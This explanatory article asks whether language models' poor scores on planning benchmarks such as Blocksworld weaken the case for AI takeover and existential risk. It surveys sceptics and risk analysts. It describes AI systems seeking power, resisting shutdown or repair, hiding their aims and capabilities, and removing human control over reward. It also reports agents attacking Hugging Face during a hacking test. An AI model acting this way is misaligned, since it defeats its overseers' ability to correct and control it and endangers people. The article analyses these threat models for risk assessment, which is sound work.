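# Whether weak planning by language models undermines the case for AI existential risk

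## Planning problems, language models and AI takeover

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. Researchers had programs that could do this by the early 1970s, and they have shared a standard notation for planning problems since 1998. Around 2022, researchers began to give language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, planning puzzles that older programs solve routinely. The models did badly, and some researchers took this as a reason not to fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain control of the world's future against human wishes. That inference connects research on puzzles about blocks and trucks to a literature on the future of humanity that shares little of its vocabulary.

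### States, actions and goals

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions. A state is a complete list of the facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In an example from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), a truck and a package are in Paris, and the package has to get to London. The plan is to load the package onto the truck, drive to London and unload it.

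The formal version adds little beyond symbols. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, the paper behind a widely used set of planning tests for language models, write a problem as P = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I the initial state and G the goal. The domain holds the facts that can vary and the available actions. Each action *a* comes with a set of preconditions prec(*a*), a set add(*a*) of facts it makes true and a set del(*a*) of facts it makes false. If *s* is the set of facts that hold now, *a* can run only when *s* contains all of prec(*a*), and the next state is

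*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

An action removes the facts it makes false from the state, adds the facts it makes true, and leaves everything else unchanged. A plan is a list of actions that ends in a state containing every fact in G, where each action can run in the state left by the previous one.

The standard notation for all this is the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL. It splits a problem into two files, one for the domain and one for the particular task (which objects exist, how they start out, what the goal is). The action of putting a block down on a table looks roughly like this:

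```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob)
               (arm-empty) (not (holding ?ob))))
```

The term `?ob` is a variable, so the one rule covers every block.

### A problem with three blocks

That action is one of four in Blocksworld, a test domain in which a single hand must restack blocks into a required arrangement, one block at a time. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

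| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty |
| Put down x | holding x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | holding x |
| Stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| Unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

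The Sussman anomaly is a planning puzzle with three blocks. C sits on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The puzzle is named after Gerald Sussman, who used it in his MIT doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973). The puzzle caused trouble for many planning programs of the time because they split a goal into parts and finished one part before starting the next.

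Suppose the planner starts with "A on B". It unstacks C from A, puts C on the table, and stacks A on B. That achieves half the goal. The other half needs B on C, but the hand can't lift B while A is on it, so the planner has to undo the first half by taking A off again. If the planner starts with "B on C" instead, it puts B on C while C is still on A, which leaves A, the block it needs to move next, at the bottom of the tower.

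The solution is to work on both halves together by clearing A, putting B on C, and only then moving A.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | C on A; A and B on table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | holding C; A and B on table; A and B clear |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on table, all clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | holding B; A and C on table; A and C clear |
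| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A and C on table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | holding A; B on C; C on table; B clear |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on table; A clear; hand empty |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks must move (C off A, B onto C and A onto B) and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down.

Many longer plans are also valid, though. A planner that stacks A on B too early, takes it off again and then continues correctly still reaches the goal, in ten steps. In "satisficing planning", any valid plan will do. In "optimal planning", the plan must be a shortest one, or one with the lowest total weight if actions are weighted differently. The gap between the two can be large. Corrêa and colleagues mention a well-known recipe for Blocksworld, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required towers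 from the bottom up. This always works, but it wastes steps whenever part of the arrangement is already right, because it takes down towers only to rebuild them.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A verifier is a program that goes through a proposed plan one action at a time, checks that the action's preconditions hold, and updates the state. At the end, it checks whether the goal has been reached. It would reject a plan that begins "pick up A" at the first step, because C is on A and so A is not clear. Valmeekam and colleagues use a verifier named VAL. Confirming that a plan is a *shortest* one takes more work, because it means ruling out every shorter plan. For that, they compare the plan's length with the optimal length.

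### The same problem in other words

People use background knowledge when they read "pick up the block", and a language model trained on millions of sentences about picking things up might do the same. To remove that help, PlanBench includes obfuscated versions of its problems, which replace the names with unrelated words or random strings but leave the structure unchanged.

In PlanBench's best-known version, Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes *attack*, "put down" becomes *succumb*, "stack" becomes *overcome* and "unstack" becomes *feast*. The facts get new names as well. A clear block has *province*, a block on the table has *planet*, an empty hand is *harmony*, holding a block is *pain*, and one block *craves* another when it lies on top of it. Sussman's problem then reads:

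- **Start:** object c craves object a; planet object a; planet object b; province object b; province object c; harmony.
- **Goal:** object a craves object b; object b craves object c.
- **Plan:** feast c from a; succumb c; attack b; overcome b from c; attack a; overcome a from b.

The prompt gives the rules in the same vocabulary. For instance, attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony to be true; afterwards those three are false and pain is true. The prompt still contains everything needed to solve the problem, but the wording no longer describes a recognizable situation.

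The change makes no difference to a classical planner, a search program that solves problems written in PDDL, such as Fast Downward or LAMA. It starts from the initial state, works out which actions have their preconditions met, computes the state each would produce, and repeats until it reaches the goal. In Sussman's problem, the only two actions possible at the start are to unstack C from A or pick up B. The obfuscated version also has two, feast c from a and attack b, and they lead to matching states. The program uses names only to tell whether two symbols are the same.

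The shortcuts that make the search fast don't depend on names either. A common one is to estimate the distance to the goal as if actions never made anything false. For the three blocks, this gives five steps rather than six, because the hand counts as empty even while it holds C, so the estimate leaves out the step of putting C down. The error is the same in both vocabularies. Valmeekam and colleagues say that the two versions are identical for a standard planner.

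### Classical and strategic planning

The problems discussed so far are classical planning problems, in which the state is fully known, actions have fixed effects and no one opposes the planner. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) describes these as problems in which the planner already has all the relevant facts and "only deliberation is required".

Planning problems can still be hard. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, five blocks in 501 and ten blocks in nearly 59 million. Classical planning in general is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Computer scientists know of no method that solves all such problems quickly. Programs like Fast Downward do well because many of the problems people care about have structure that the programs can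 exploit with a good estimate of the distance to the goal.

Real-world tasks violate the assumptions of classical planning. Blocksworld would violate them too if a screen hid one of the stacks, the hand sometimes dropped a block, and a rival moved a block after each of the planner's actions. The six-step plan would then be almost useless. The planner would need something more like a tree, with an action ready for each possible event, and would have to guess the rival's goals and responses.

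Strategic planning is planning of this kind towards distant goals, under uncertainty and against opponents who respond. It also draws on different knowledge. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says a planner has "strategic awareness" if its picture of the world is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the physical environment. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith adds that strategic awareness comes in degrees. Fast Downward can solve block-stacking problems but has no strategic awareness.

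### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word (or piece of a word). It writes an answer by repeating this step, adding each prediction to the input before making the next. If someone describes the three blocks and asks for only the plan, the model writes the first action before it has written anything about the second.

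A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further, using reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, and the rewards often come from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that these "chains of thought" let a system break a task into smaller steps but require more computation each time someone uses it. On Sussman's problem, the model might try "A on B" first, run into the conflict and start over before giving its answer. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example, and Valmeekam and colleagues thought it different enough from its predecessors to deserve a new name, "large reasoning model".

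An agent is a language model (today usually a reasoning model) run in a loop, acting through tools and seeing the results. The tools may include a web browser, a memory store or control of a computer, and developers call the code that connects the tools to the model "scaffolding". Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agents differ from earlier generative systems because they can act and directly affect their environment. Because of the loop, an agent doesn't have to plan the whole sequence correctly in advance. It can try to pick up block A, receive an error message, and unstack block C instead.

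The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "autonomous planning" broadly, as developing *and executing* multi-step strategies with little or no human guidance. A system could be good at this even if it writes poor plans in one go, provided that it notices its mistakes and they don't set it back much.

### Takeover and existential risk

A takeover is AI systems gaining control of the world's course against human wishes. Much of the policy literature instead uses a related term, "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies to scenarios where general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The two overlap, but a program that copied itself across the internet faster than anyone could delete it would be out of control and yet might not control anything itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes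 the related point that if AI causes enough disruption, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but civilisation can never recover or choose its own direction again. Because the loss must be permanent, a disaster that kills a great many people falls outside the definition if humanity recovers.

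Neither AI takeover nor existential catastrophe implies the other. If AI systems seized control and people regained it ten years later, there might well be no permanent loss. Whether even a permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe depends a lot on what the systems in charge then do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that losing control for good "will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe", though it expects most such futures to be worse than they could have been, and some to be dystopian. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument claim by claim, likewise lists as separate claims that humanity would be permanently disempowered and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Conversely, a large enough asteroid or a pandemic engineered by people could end humanity without an AI takeover.

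## The sceptical argument and who has made it

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, made an early version of the argument that poor planning makes language models safe, as a joke. In April 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, he wrote a Twitter thread for anyone afraid that the model would go rogue and kill people. "Worry not," he wrote. "Planning has got your back." He said they only had to give GPT-4 a simple planning problem of a few steps (Kambhampati, 2023).

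The joke rested on test results. GPT-4 had solved about 30% of his group's Blocksworld problems, up from about 5% a year earlier. Kambhampati wondered whether the model had got better at planning or the problems had been in its training data, since his group had posted them online. When a colleague disguised the names in the problems, the score fell to about 3%, while classical planners still solved every problem. In a column later that year for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Kambhampati called the remark "tongue-in-cheek". His serious claim was that nothing in the studies showed GPT-4 could produce executable plans on its own.

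Behind the joke is a serious argument that a system unable to work out how to restack a few blocks surely can't work out how to overpower humanity. The defence wouldn't literally work, because a rogue system could ignore the puzzle or hand it to a classical planner.

Kambhampati himself doesn't draw that inference. He argues in his column that language models retrieve something close to what they have seen in training rather than reason. He recommends having the model propose candidate plans and an external planner, verifier or human expert check and repair them. Anyone who wants to use his results to rule out a takeover has to explain why a dangerous system couldn't work the same way.

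### Saba's five steps

Walid Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the same magazine's blog, makes the argument in earnest. Aunt Edna is an imaginary person of ordinary common sense, and Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, wants to persuade her that she can sleep well. He sets aside the harm that people do with tools such as knives or nuclear energy. The danger he has in mind would come from an entity that itself decides to cause harm. He argues roughly as follows that no language model could be such an entity, which he calls E:

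1. To cause harm, E has to devise a plan P to achieve a goal G.
2. The plan has subgoals g1, g2, …, gn.
3. Before E moves on to g2, it has to know that it has accomplished g1.
4. To know that, it has to know what is true now that was not true before.
5. E cannot decide what is true and what is not, so it cannot cause harm.

Saba's argument doesn't depend on planning tests. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a language model could devise a plan, but thinks it would still get stuck because it could never tell whether it was making progress. By this reasoning, even a model with a perfect score on PlanBench would fail at step 5.

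Saba supports that step by pointing out that language models take in text with no way to tell true sentences from false ones, and process it only by multiplying and adding. He calls them a "passive statistical mesh". That is a fair description of a model that only answers questions, since it cannot check what has changed in the world, as an agent can.

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a program that puts dates in the wrong order. A sensible first subgoal is to write a short test that exposes the fault. The agent writes the test and runs it, and the test fails. The agent then edits the program and runs the test again, and it passes. The computer returns this result as text, which becomes part of the model's input, and the model goes on to the next subgoal, perhaps checking that the edit broke nothing else. So the agent has information about what has become true, as step 4 requires.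 The model didn't need an inner faculty for recognising truth, because running the test produced the answer and the model only had to use it.

A more basic problem is that none of the five steps depends on the goal being harmful. If G is "fix the date bug", the same reasoning would prove that no language model can complete a multi-stage repair. Yet the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, observes that millions of software developers use agents built on language models every day, with minimal issues. Newport is not an alarmist, since he thinks the companies building these models have no idea how to create superintelligence.

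Saba could reply that an agent reading "test passed" doesn't really know anything, because knowledge is a mental state and language models have no mental states. But in that sense of "know", step 3 is false, because the agent moves on to the next subgoal anyway. The argument needs a single sense of "know" in which language models can't know things and no plan can proceed without knowing them, and coding agents suggest that there isn't one.

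The same is true of harmful goals. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport blames OpenAI for a reckless experiment, and he may well be right. But Saba's five steps are about what agents are able to do, which doesn't depend on who was to blame for the attack.

Saba's premise does support a narrower point, that poor feedback would make a takeover harder and more error-prone. In a 2026 interview that the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網 reported under the title *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, named programming as the field where language models are most reliable, because people can check code afterwards. Even there, he added, a coding agent has deleted a hard disk by mistake. Many subgoals in a takeover would have no such check. An AI system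 trying to deceive an official can't run a test to confirm that it has succeeded, and an official who has seen through the deception may pretend otherwise. But human conspirators have the same difficulty and act on their best guess, so poor feedback falls far short of establishing Saba's conclusion that "entities like LLMs can never be harmful".

### LeCun and the house cat

In October 2024, when LeCun worked at Meta, the *Wall Street Journal* asked him whether to fear that AIs "will soon grow so powerful that they pose a hazard to us". Mind Matters, which reprints the exchange, gives his answer as "complete B.S." TechSpot presented this as an answer to the broader question of whether AI will ever become smart enough to threaten humanity. The difference matters because someone can deny that AI will soon be a hazard and still think it might become one in thirty years.

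TechSpot reports that LeCun said language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He likes to compare them with cats, which have a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory and some ability to reason and plan. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes his earlier reply to a departing OpenAI researcher who had called for work on controlling ultra-intelligent AI. LeCun wrote that researchers would first need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. Planning is only one of the abilities he lists, and it isn't clear how confident he would remain if language models could plan but still lacked the others.

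LeCun has since put the point about planning more strongly. Early in 2026 he told the *New York Times* that some systems can plan what they are going to do, but that language models "absolutely cannot do that". In the same interview, which DT Next reprinted as *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd' is marching into a dead end*, he rejected the idea that AI systems are intrinsically dangerous. By October he was saying that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

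This is probably the best-placed recent restatement of the sceptical argument, but LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is trying to build AI that *can* plan, so AI's inability to plan can't be his only reason for confidence. His interview in 鉅亨網 suggests that he also relies on the design of the systems he proposes. They would simulate the consequences of possible actions, discard any sequence that breaks a safety constraint, and choose among the rest. He says this design would make it impossible for a system to violate its constraints, but he concedes that its designers could specify the objective wrongly or that its predictions could be inaccurate. Many stories of AI takeover begin with a badly specified objective, so this part of his case would need a separate defence, which results from Blocksworld can't provide.

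LeCun also thinks weak planning carries its own risks. In a lecture that April, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which "might be dangerous". His October comments on the Hugging Face attack are consistent with this. According to *Está delirando*, a report by the Argentine outlet El Destape, he argued that the agents did what their designers built them to do and that OpenAI had failed to isolate them properly. On this view, an agent that plans badly may be bad at seizing power but still pose a serious risk of accidents.

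### Baum's risk analysis

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is much more cautious. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), he lists seven characteristics an AI system might need in order to take over and compares them with what language models could do at the time. He bases the first six on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

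| | Characteristic | Meaning | Baum on the models of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Intelligence amplification | Raising its own abilities, for instance with more computing power or changes to its code | Demonstrations in narrow domains; a large gap remains |
| C2 | Strategizing | Planning towards distant goals in complex settings with intelligent opposition | Poor even on basic tasks |
| C3 | Social manipulation | Getting people and institutions to help, knowingly or not | Substantial promise, though models make things up |
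| C4 | Hacking | Exploiting security flaws despite human opposition | A useful tool for people, but well short of acting alone |
| C5 | Technology research | Creating new technologies to use against humans | A useful tool for people, but well short of acting alone |
| C6 | Economic productivity | Earning money, or automating so much that people become unnecessary | Substantial promise, but a tenuous business |
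| C7 | Dangerous goals | Pursuing goals that would lead to takeover and catastrophe | Unclear |

C2 is close to what "strategic planning" means here. Baum combines the seven in what he describes as a highly simplified model:

*R* = *P*_T(C1, …, C6) × *P*_K(C7)

*R* is the risk of a takeover that ends in catastrophe. *P*_T is the probability that the systems are able to take over, which depends on the first six characteristics. *P*_K is the probability that catastrophe follows if they are able, which depends on their goals. Because the equation multiplies the two probabilities, a very small *P*_T keeps the risk small however dangerous the goals are. Baum puts no numbers into the equation, but for illustration, if *P*_T were 1 in 1,000 and *P*_K were one half, the risk would be 1 in 2,000.

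Planning affects *P*_T in the equation, but how much depends on how the six capabilities combine, which Baum leaves open. If takeover required strategizing, a system that couldn't strategize would have a *P*_T of zero, but if exceptional skill at persuasion or hacking could make up for poor strategy, *P*_T could stay well above zero. Baum warns that his characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient, but he finds it hard to imagine a takeover without significant strategizing and calls it "arguably the single most important capability for takeover".

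Baum judged that the models of the time didn't have it. His evidence includes the work of Kambhampati's group and a small experiment in which Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that would still make sense with the words in reverse order. "Alice likes Bob" passes this test. GPT-4 offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Baum also noted that language models sometimes produced text about avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, which would help a system pursue almost any goal. He didn't treat this as proof of strategy, because a model might be reproducing patterns from its training text.

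Baum concluded that the probability of those models being capable of takeover was "low—perhaps very low". He did not call it zero because the models might have undiscovered abilities, researchers might be wrong about what a takeover requires, or a model might be hiding what it could do. He observed that this last possibility is hard to rule out for any AI system.

For future models, he said only that the risk was probably low, and that this was his own view, with which other well-informed people would disagree. Experts were divided over whether deep learning, the technique behind language models, could ever produce every kind of intelligence, and existing models had already shown abilities nobody expected. He thought it right to give some "nontrivial probability" to larger models causing a takeover catastrophe, and he recommended watching for warning signs.

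Parts of his table are out of date since 2024, as he expected they might be. He saw little takeover risk in hacking partly because all his examples were of people using language models as tools. According to El Destape, the agents that attacked Hugging Face two years later acted autonomously. That doesn't show they could strategize on the scale a takeover would need, but it does mean we can't assume that his estimate of *P*_T for the models he examined also holds for later ones.

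### Accepting the weakness, doubting the comfort

Other writers agree that language models can't plan but draw more limited conclusions. In the popular essay *Not a Mastermind*, Wee treats planning as a basic skill for any would-be schemer and uses Kambhampati's obfuscation result to argue that language models only imitate planning. She also considers contrary evidence from researchers at Anthropic, who found that a model writing a poem picked the rhyming word first and then composed the line to lead up to it. Her adviser Keith Duggar compares this to a marble rolling down a mountainside whose shape comes from training, so that the rhyme "was always going to land there".

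The comparison doesn't settle much, because a classical planner running on a computer also follows a fixed course from its starting state and still plans well. Wee's conclusion is modest in any case. She calls language models "dumb dangerous", meaning that they have no hidden goals but could still issue instructions that would be deadly if someone carried them out, particularly once people connect them to other systems.

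In a post about his *New Yorker* article "Can an A.I. Make Plans?", Newport (2024) made the stronger claim that a language model alone will never truly plan, however large it becomes, because it can't simulate the future. He added that this doesn't necessarily make people safe from a real version of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, because other programs can simulate the future and engineers were already combining them with language models.

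In *These are my reasons to worry less about loss of control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer doubts that language models will become capable enough for a takeover, but expects someone to eventually invent an approach that captures the remaining advantages of the human brain. The writer has therefore shifted part of their estimate of AI doom from language models to other kinds of AI.

### Six premises

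None of these authors sets out every step between a failed planning test and the claim that AI poses no existential risk. Filling in the steps gives six premises:

1. A takeover needs an AI capable of strategic planning.
2. Language models do badly on planning benchmarks.
3. Later systems will not overcome this.
4. The benchmarks measure the planning that a takeover needs.
5. Nothing else will supply the missing plans.
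6. No serious route to existential catastrophe does without an AI planner.

Premise 2 is the only one that a benchmark can establish directly, and it may stop being true when a new model is released. Premise 4 links performance on the test to planning in the real world. Without it, a low score in Blocksworld might have little bearing on whether a model is dangerous. Premise 5 rules out combining a language model with a planning program, which Kambhampati recommends and Newport warns about, and it has to rule out human helpers too.

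Premise 3 covers all "later systems", not just language models, because a takeover by another kind of AI would still be a takeover. Evidence that language models have reached a limit therefore isn't enough to support it. LeCun and the LessWrong writer both doubt that language models will learn to plan well, but LeCun is building a different kind of system that is meant to plan, and the LessWrong writer expects somebody to invent one.

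### Three conclusions

People who cite weak planning as a reason not to worry may be drawing any of three conclusions, which need different amounts of support.

The most modest conclusion is that today's models cannot take over. This follows from premises 1, 2, 4 and 5. If a takeover needs strategic planning, the tests measure that ability, the models fail the tests and nothing else makes up for that weakness, then the models can't take over. Progress next year would not affect this conclusion, because it covers only the models that exist now.

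To conclude that *future* systems cannot take over, one also needs premise 3, that the weakness will last. Concluding that the whole case for existential risk from AI fails requires premise 6 as well, because AI might lead to a civilisation's permanent ruin without any AI system having planned it. If a premise is false, the argument no longer supports the conclusions that depend on it, though they might still be true for other reasons.

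The authors divide as follows.

| Author | Today's models cannot take over | Future systems cannot take over | The whole case fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kambhampati | Only in jest | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Saba | Yes | Yes, for language models | Yes |
| LeCun | Yes | Not by language models; he expects other AI to plan | Yes, but not because AI can't plan |
| Baum | Very probably | Probably low risk, but not zero | No |
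| Wee | Implied: they can't scheme | Implied, for language models | Not claimed; she grants that they can do deadly harm |
| Newport in 2024 | Not necessarily | No, if engineers add planning programs | No |
| *These are my reasons to worry less about loss of control* | Implied | Doubtful for language models, possible for other AI | No |

Only Saba and LeCun reject the whole case, and neither reaches that conclusion through the six premises. Saba relies on a claim about truth, and coding agents are a counterexample to it. LeCun thinks that language models can't plan, but he expects AI that can, and he is reassured by the way he intends to design it.

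## How the case for existential risk relies on planning

Many of the people who worry most about an AI takeover accept premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that a takeover requires an AI capable of strategic planning. Several define a dangerous system partly by its ability to plan. They disagree with the sceptics mainly about premise 3, because they expect later systems to plan well. They also disagree with each other about how much planning a takeover would require.

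### Planning in Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith gives the most explicit version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first made public in April 2021. He focuses on systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". A system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It does "agentic planning" if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third property is strategic awareness, the grasp of power and its effects that Fast Downward lacks.

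His concept of agentic planning includes AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and some self-driving cars, but not thermostats or forest fires. The objectives need not be long-term, and a planner may consist of many parts, none of which plans by itself. But a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify unless it is choosing its words to promote some objective of its own.

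Carlsmith's argument does not require superhuman planning. The system has to outperform the best humans at *some* powerful set of tasks, which could be hacking or biology, but its understanding of strategy need only be about as good as a person's. Carlsmith admits that these requirements are low, and that some systems that meet them might not be very threatening.

Carlsmith cares about planning because it could give a malfunctioning AI system a reason to seek power. Suppose a system runs an electrical grid that serves two towns, and a flaw in its objectives leads it to cut off one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but engineers can find the fault and fix it. A system that planned with strategic awareness could work out that more computing power would help it route electricity to the town it favoured, and that engineers could stop it by switching it off. It would then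 have a reason to break into other computers and resist the repair. Power helps with almost any objective, so planners with very different flawed objectives should tend to seek it. Carlsmith calls this tendency "instrumental convergence".

His argument has six premises, here lettered A to F. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| | Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | If AI could not plan |
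|---|---|---|---|
| A | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | False by definition |
| B | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | The demand could remain, with nothing to meet it |
| C | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | No such systems to compare, though flawed objectives remain a problem |
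| D | Some deployed APS systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | False |
| E | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | False |
| F | That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Unaffected |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each premise in the report. He treats all these numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

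If AI could not plan, A would be false and the product would be zero. Some risk would remain, because Carlsmith regards the product as a lower bound. For example, systems that fall short of his definition might also seek power, and he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. But he also says he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that any one premise was false. So by his account, a proof that AI will not be able to plan before 2070 would rule out most of the danger he describes.

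Premise C rests partly on problems that can arise without planning, such as training that produces the wrong behaviour. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers trained a system to win a boat race by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle the same few blocks forever. But people don't have to outwit a system that misbehaves without planning.

Carlsmith's main doubt about premise B is that people may not need APS systems for most useful work. He notes that claims of the form "humans do this task using that ability, so AI will need the ability too" have a poor track record. If AI systems that can't plan could do most of what people want, there would be less reason to build ones that can, and he says he would find this substantially comforting. This reassurance depends on AI succeeding without planning, whereas the sceptics' argument starts from AI's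 failures.

The same track record should also make us a little wary of premise 1. People who seize power generally plan to do so, but it doesn't follow that an AI system would have to plan to gain it.

### Planning as a condition of danger elsewhere

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the source of most of Baum's list, includes strategizing among six "superpowers" that an AI might use to gain control. In Bostrom's main takeover scenario, a single system works out a robust plan, conceals its aims while it prepares, and acts openly only once it is strong enough. Bostrom thinks the system need not start out as a good strategist, because an AI that was good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire the other superpowers later.

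Toby Shevlane and colleagues, in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), make a weaker claim. They list long-horizon planning as one of nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. A model with this capability can make plans with many interdependent steps, adapt them to unexpected obstacles or adversaries, and do so in unfamiliar settings without relying heavily on trial and error. This is quite close to strategic planning. But the list also includes capabilities such as hacking and acquiring weapons, and a model could be dangerous with only some of the nine. For example, a person who wanted to attack a power station could plan the attack and use the model for the hacking.

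In the journal *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) go further and argue for regulating long-term planning itself. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* starts with agents that developers train by reinforcement learning and that plan over long periods far more effectively than humans. If such an agent aims to maximise its reward and people sometimes withhold it, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their control over the reward, given the opportunity. The paper argues that long-term planning agents in general would have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, however developers had trained them. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues doubt that tests would reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent, so they propose that regulators forbid developers to build one.

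*Regulating advanced artificial agents* sets a much higher threshold than Carlsmith does. An AI that planned as well as a competent manager might count as an APS system if it were also the world's best hacker, but it would not plan "far more effectively than humans". Evidence that AI will never become a superhuman planner would therefore rebut the paper's argument but leave much of Carlsmith's intact.

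Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, come closest to stating premise 1 outright. They expect any AI plan to take control of humanity to be complex and take a long time, so they consider AI systems capable of long-term planning particularly dangerous. In their sketch of a takeover, an AI first plans carefully and gathers resources and skills, then gains influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempowers humanity, perhaps with engineered bioweapons.

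Bengio and colleagues also agree with the sceptics about the systems of the time, writing that in early 2025 the leading models could plan effectively only over a fairly small number of steps. On software tasks that took a few hours, Anthropic's Claude did as well as good human programmers or better, but humans still did better on longer tasks. Bengio and colleagues even suggest limiting how far ahead an AI can plan to make it safer. They think weak planning protects people, but they don't expect it to last unless developers choose to preserve it, and they note that much research aims to extend how far ahead AI can plan.

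It is less clear whether an AI that can plan well would also want anything dangerous. The forum post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that an AI that sticks to a long-term plan, and finds ways round whatever obstacles arise, is already steering events towards a particular outcome, and that it is hard to imagine such an AI without something like goals. If that is right, poor planning is reassuring for a second reason, because a system that can't carry out long plans is also less likely to have aims that would lead it to take over.

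*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a world in which AI systems make strategic plans and forecast business dynamics to keep Walmart profitable, but have no wish to remake the universe for Walmart's benefit. They behave like someone doing a job that doesn't include seizing control of the world. If AI systems were like this, even excellent planning would not be sufficient for a takeover. It might still be necessary, which is all that premise 1 claims.

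### A present weakness and future systems

These arguments are about systems that nobody has built yet. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, is about risks from "upcoming, advanced AI systems". *Position* (2025), a paper on how to regulate AI agents, links the risk of human extinction to agents that "will soon acquire" sophisticated planning. Grace guesses that current training produces something more like a bundle of reflexes than a single-minded pursuer of goals, and adds that "present systems aren't the concern".

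In 2021 Carlsmith wrote that AI systems at the time lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both, so his 5% estimate of existential risk already allowed for weak planning. A test in 2022 in which language models planned badly would have confirmed that assumption, and would lower his estimate only if it also changed what he expected of future systems.

Carlsmith's argument relies on that expectation mainly in premise A. To support his 65%, he cites expert surveys, a public forecasting site, and a model that compares trends in machine learning with estimates of the computation in a human brain. None of these forecasts planning ability in particular. Anyone who cites weak planning as a reason to lower the 65% has to explain why planning would stay weak despite the progress those forecasts predict.

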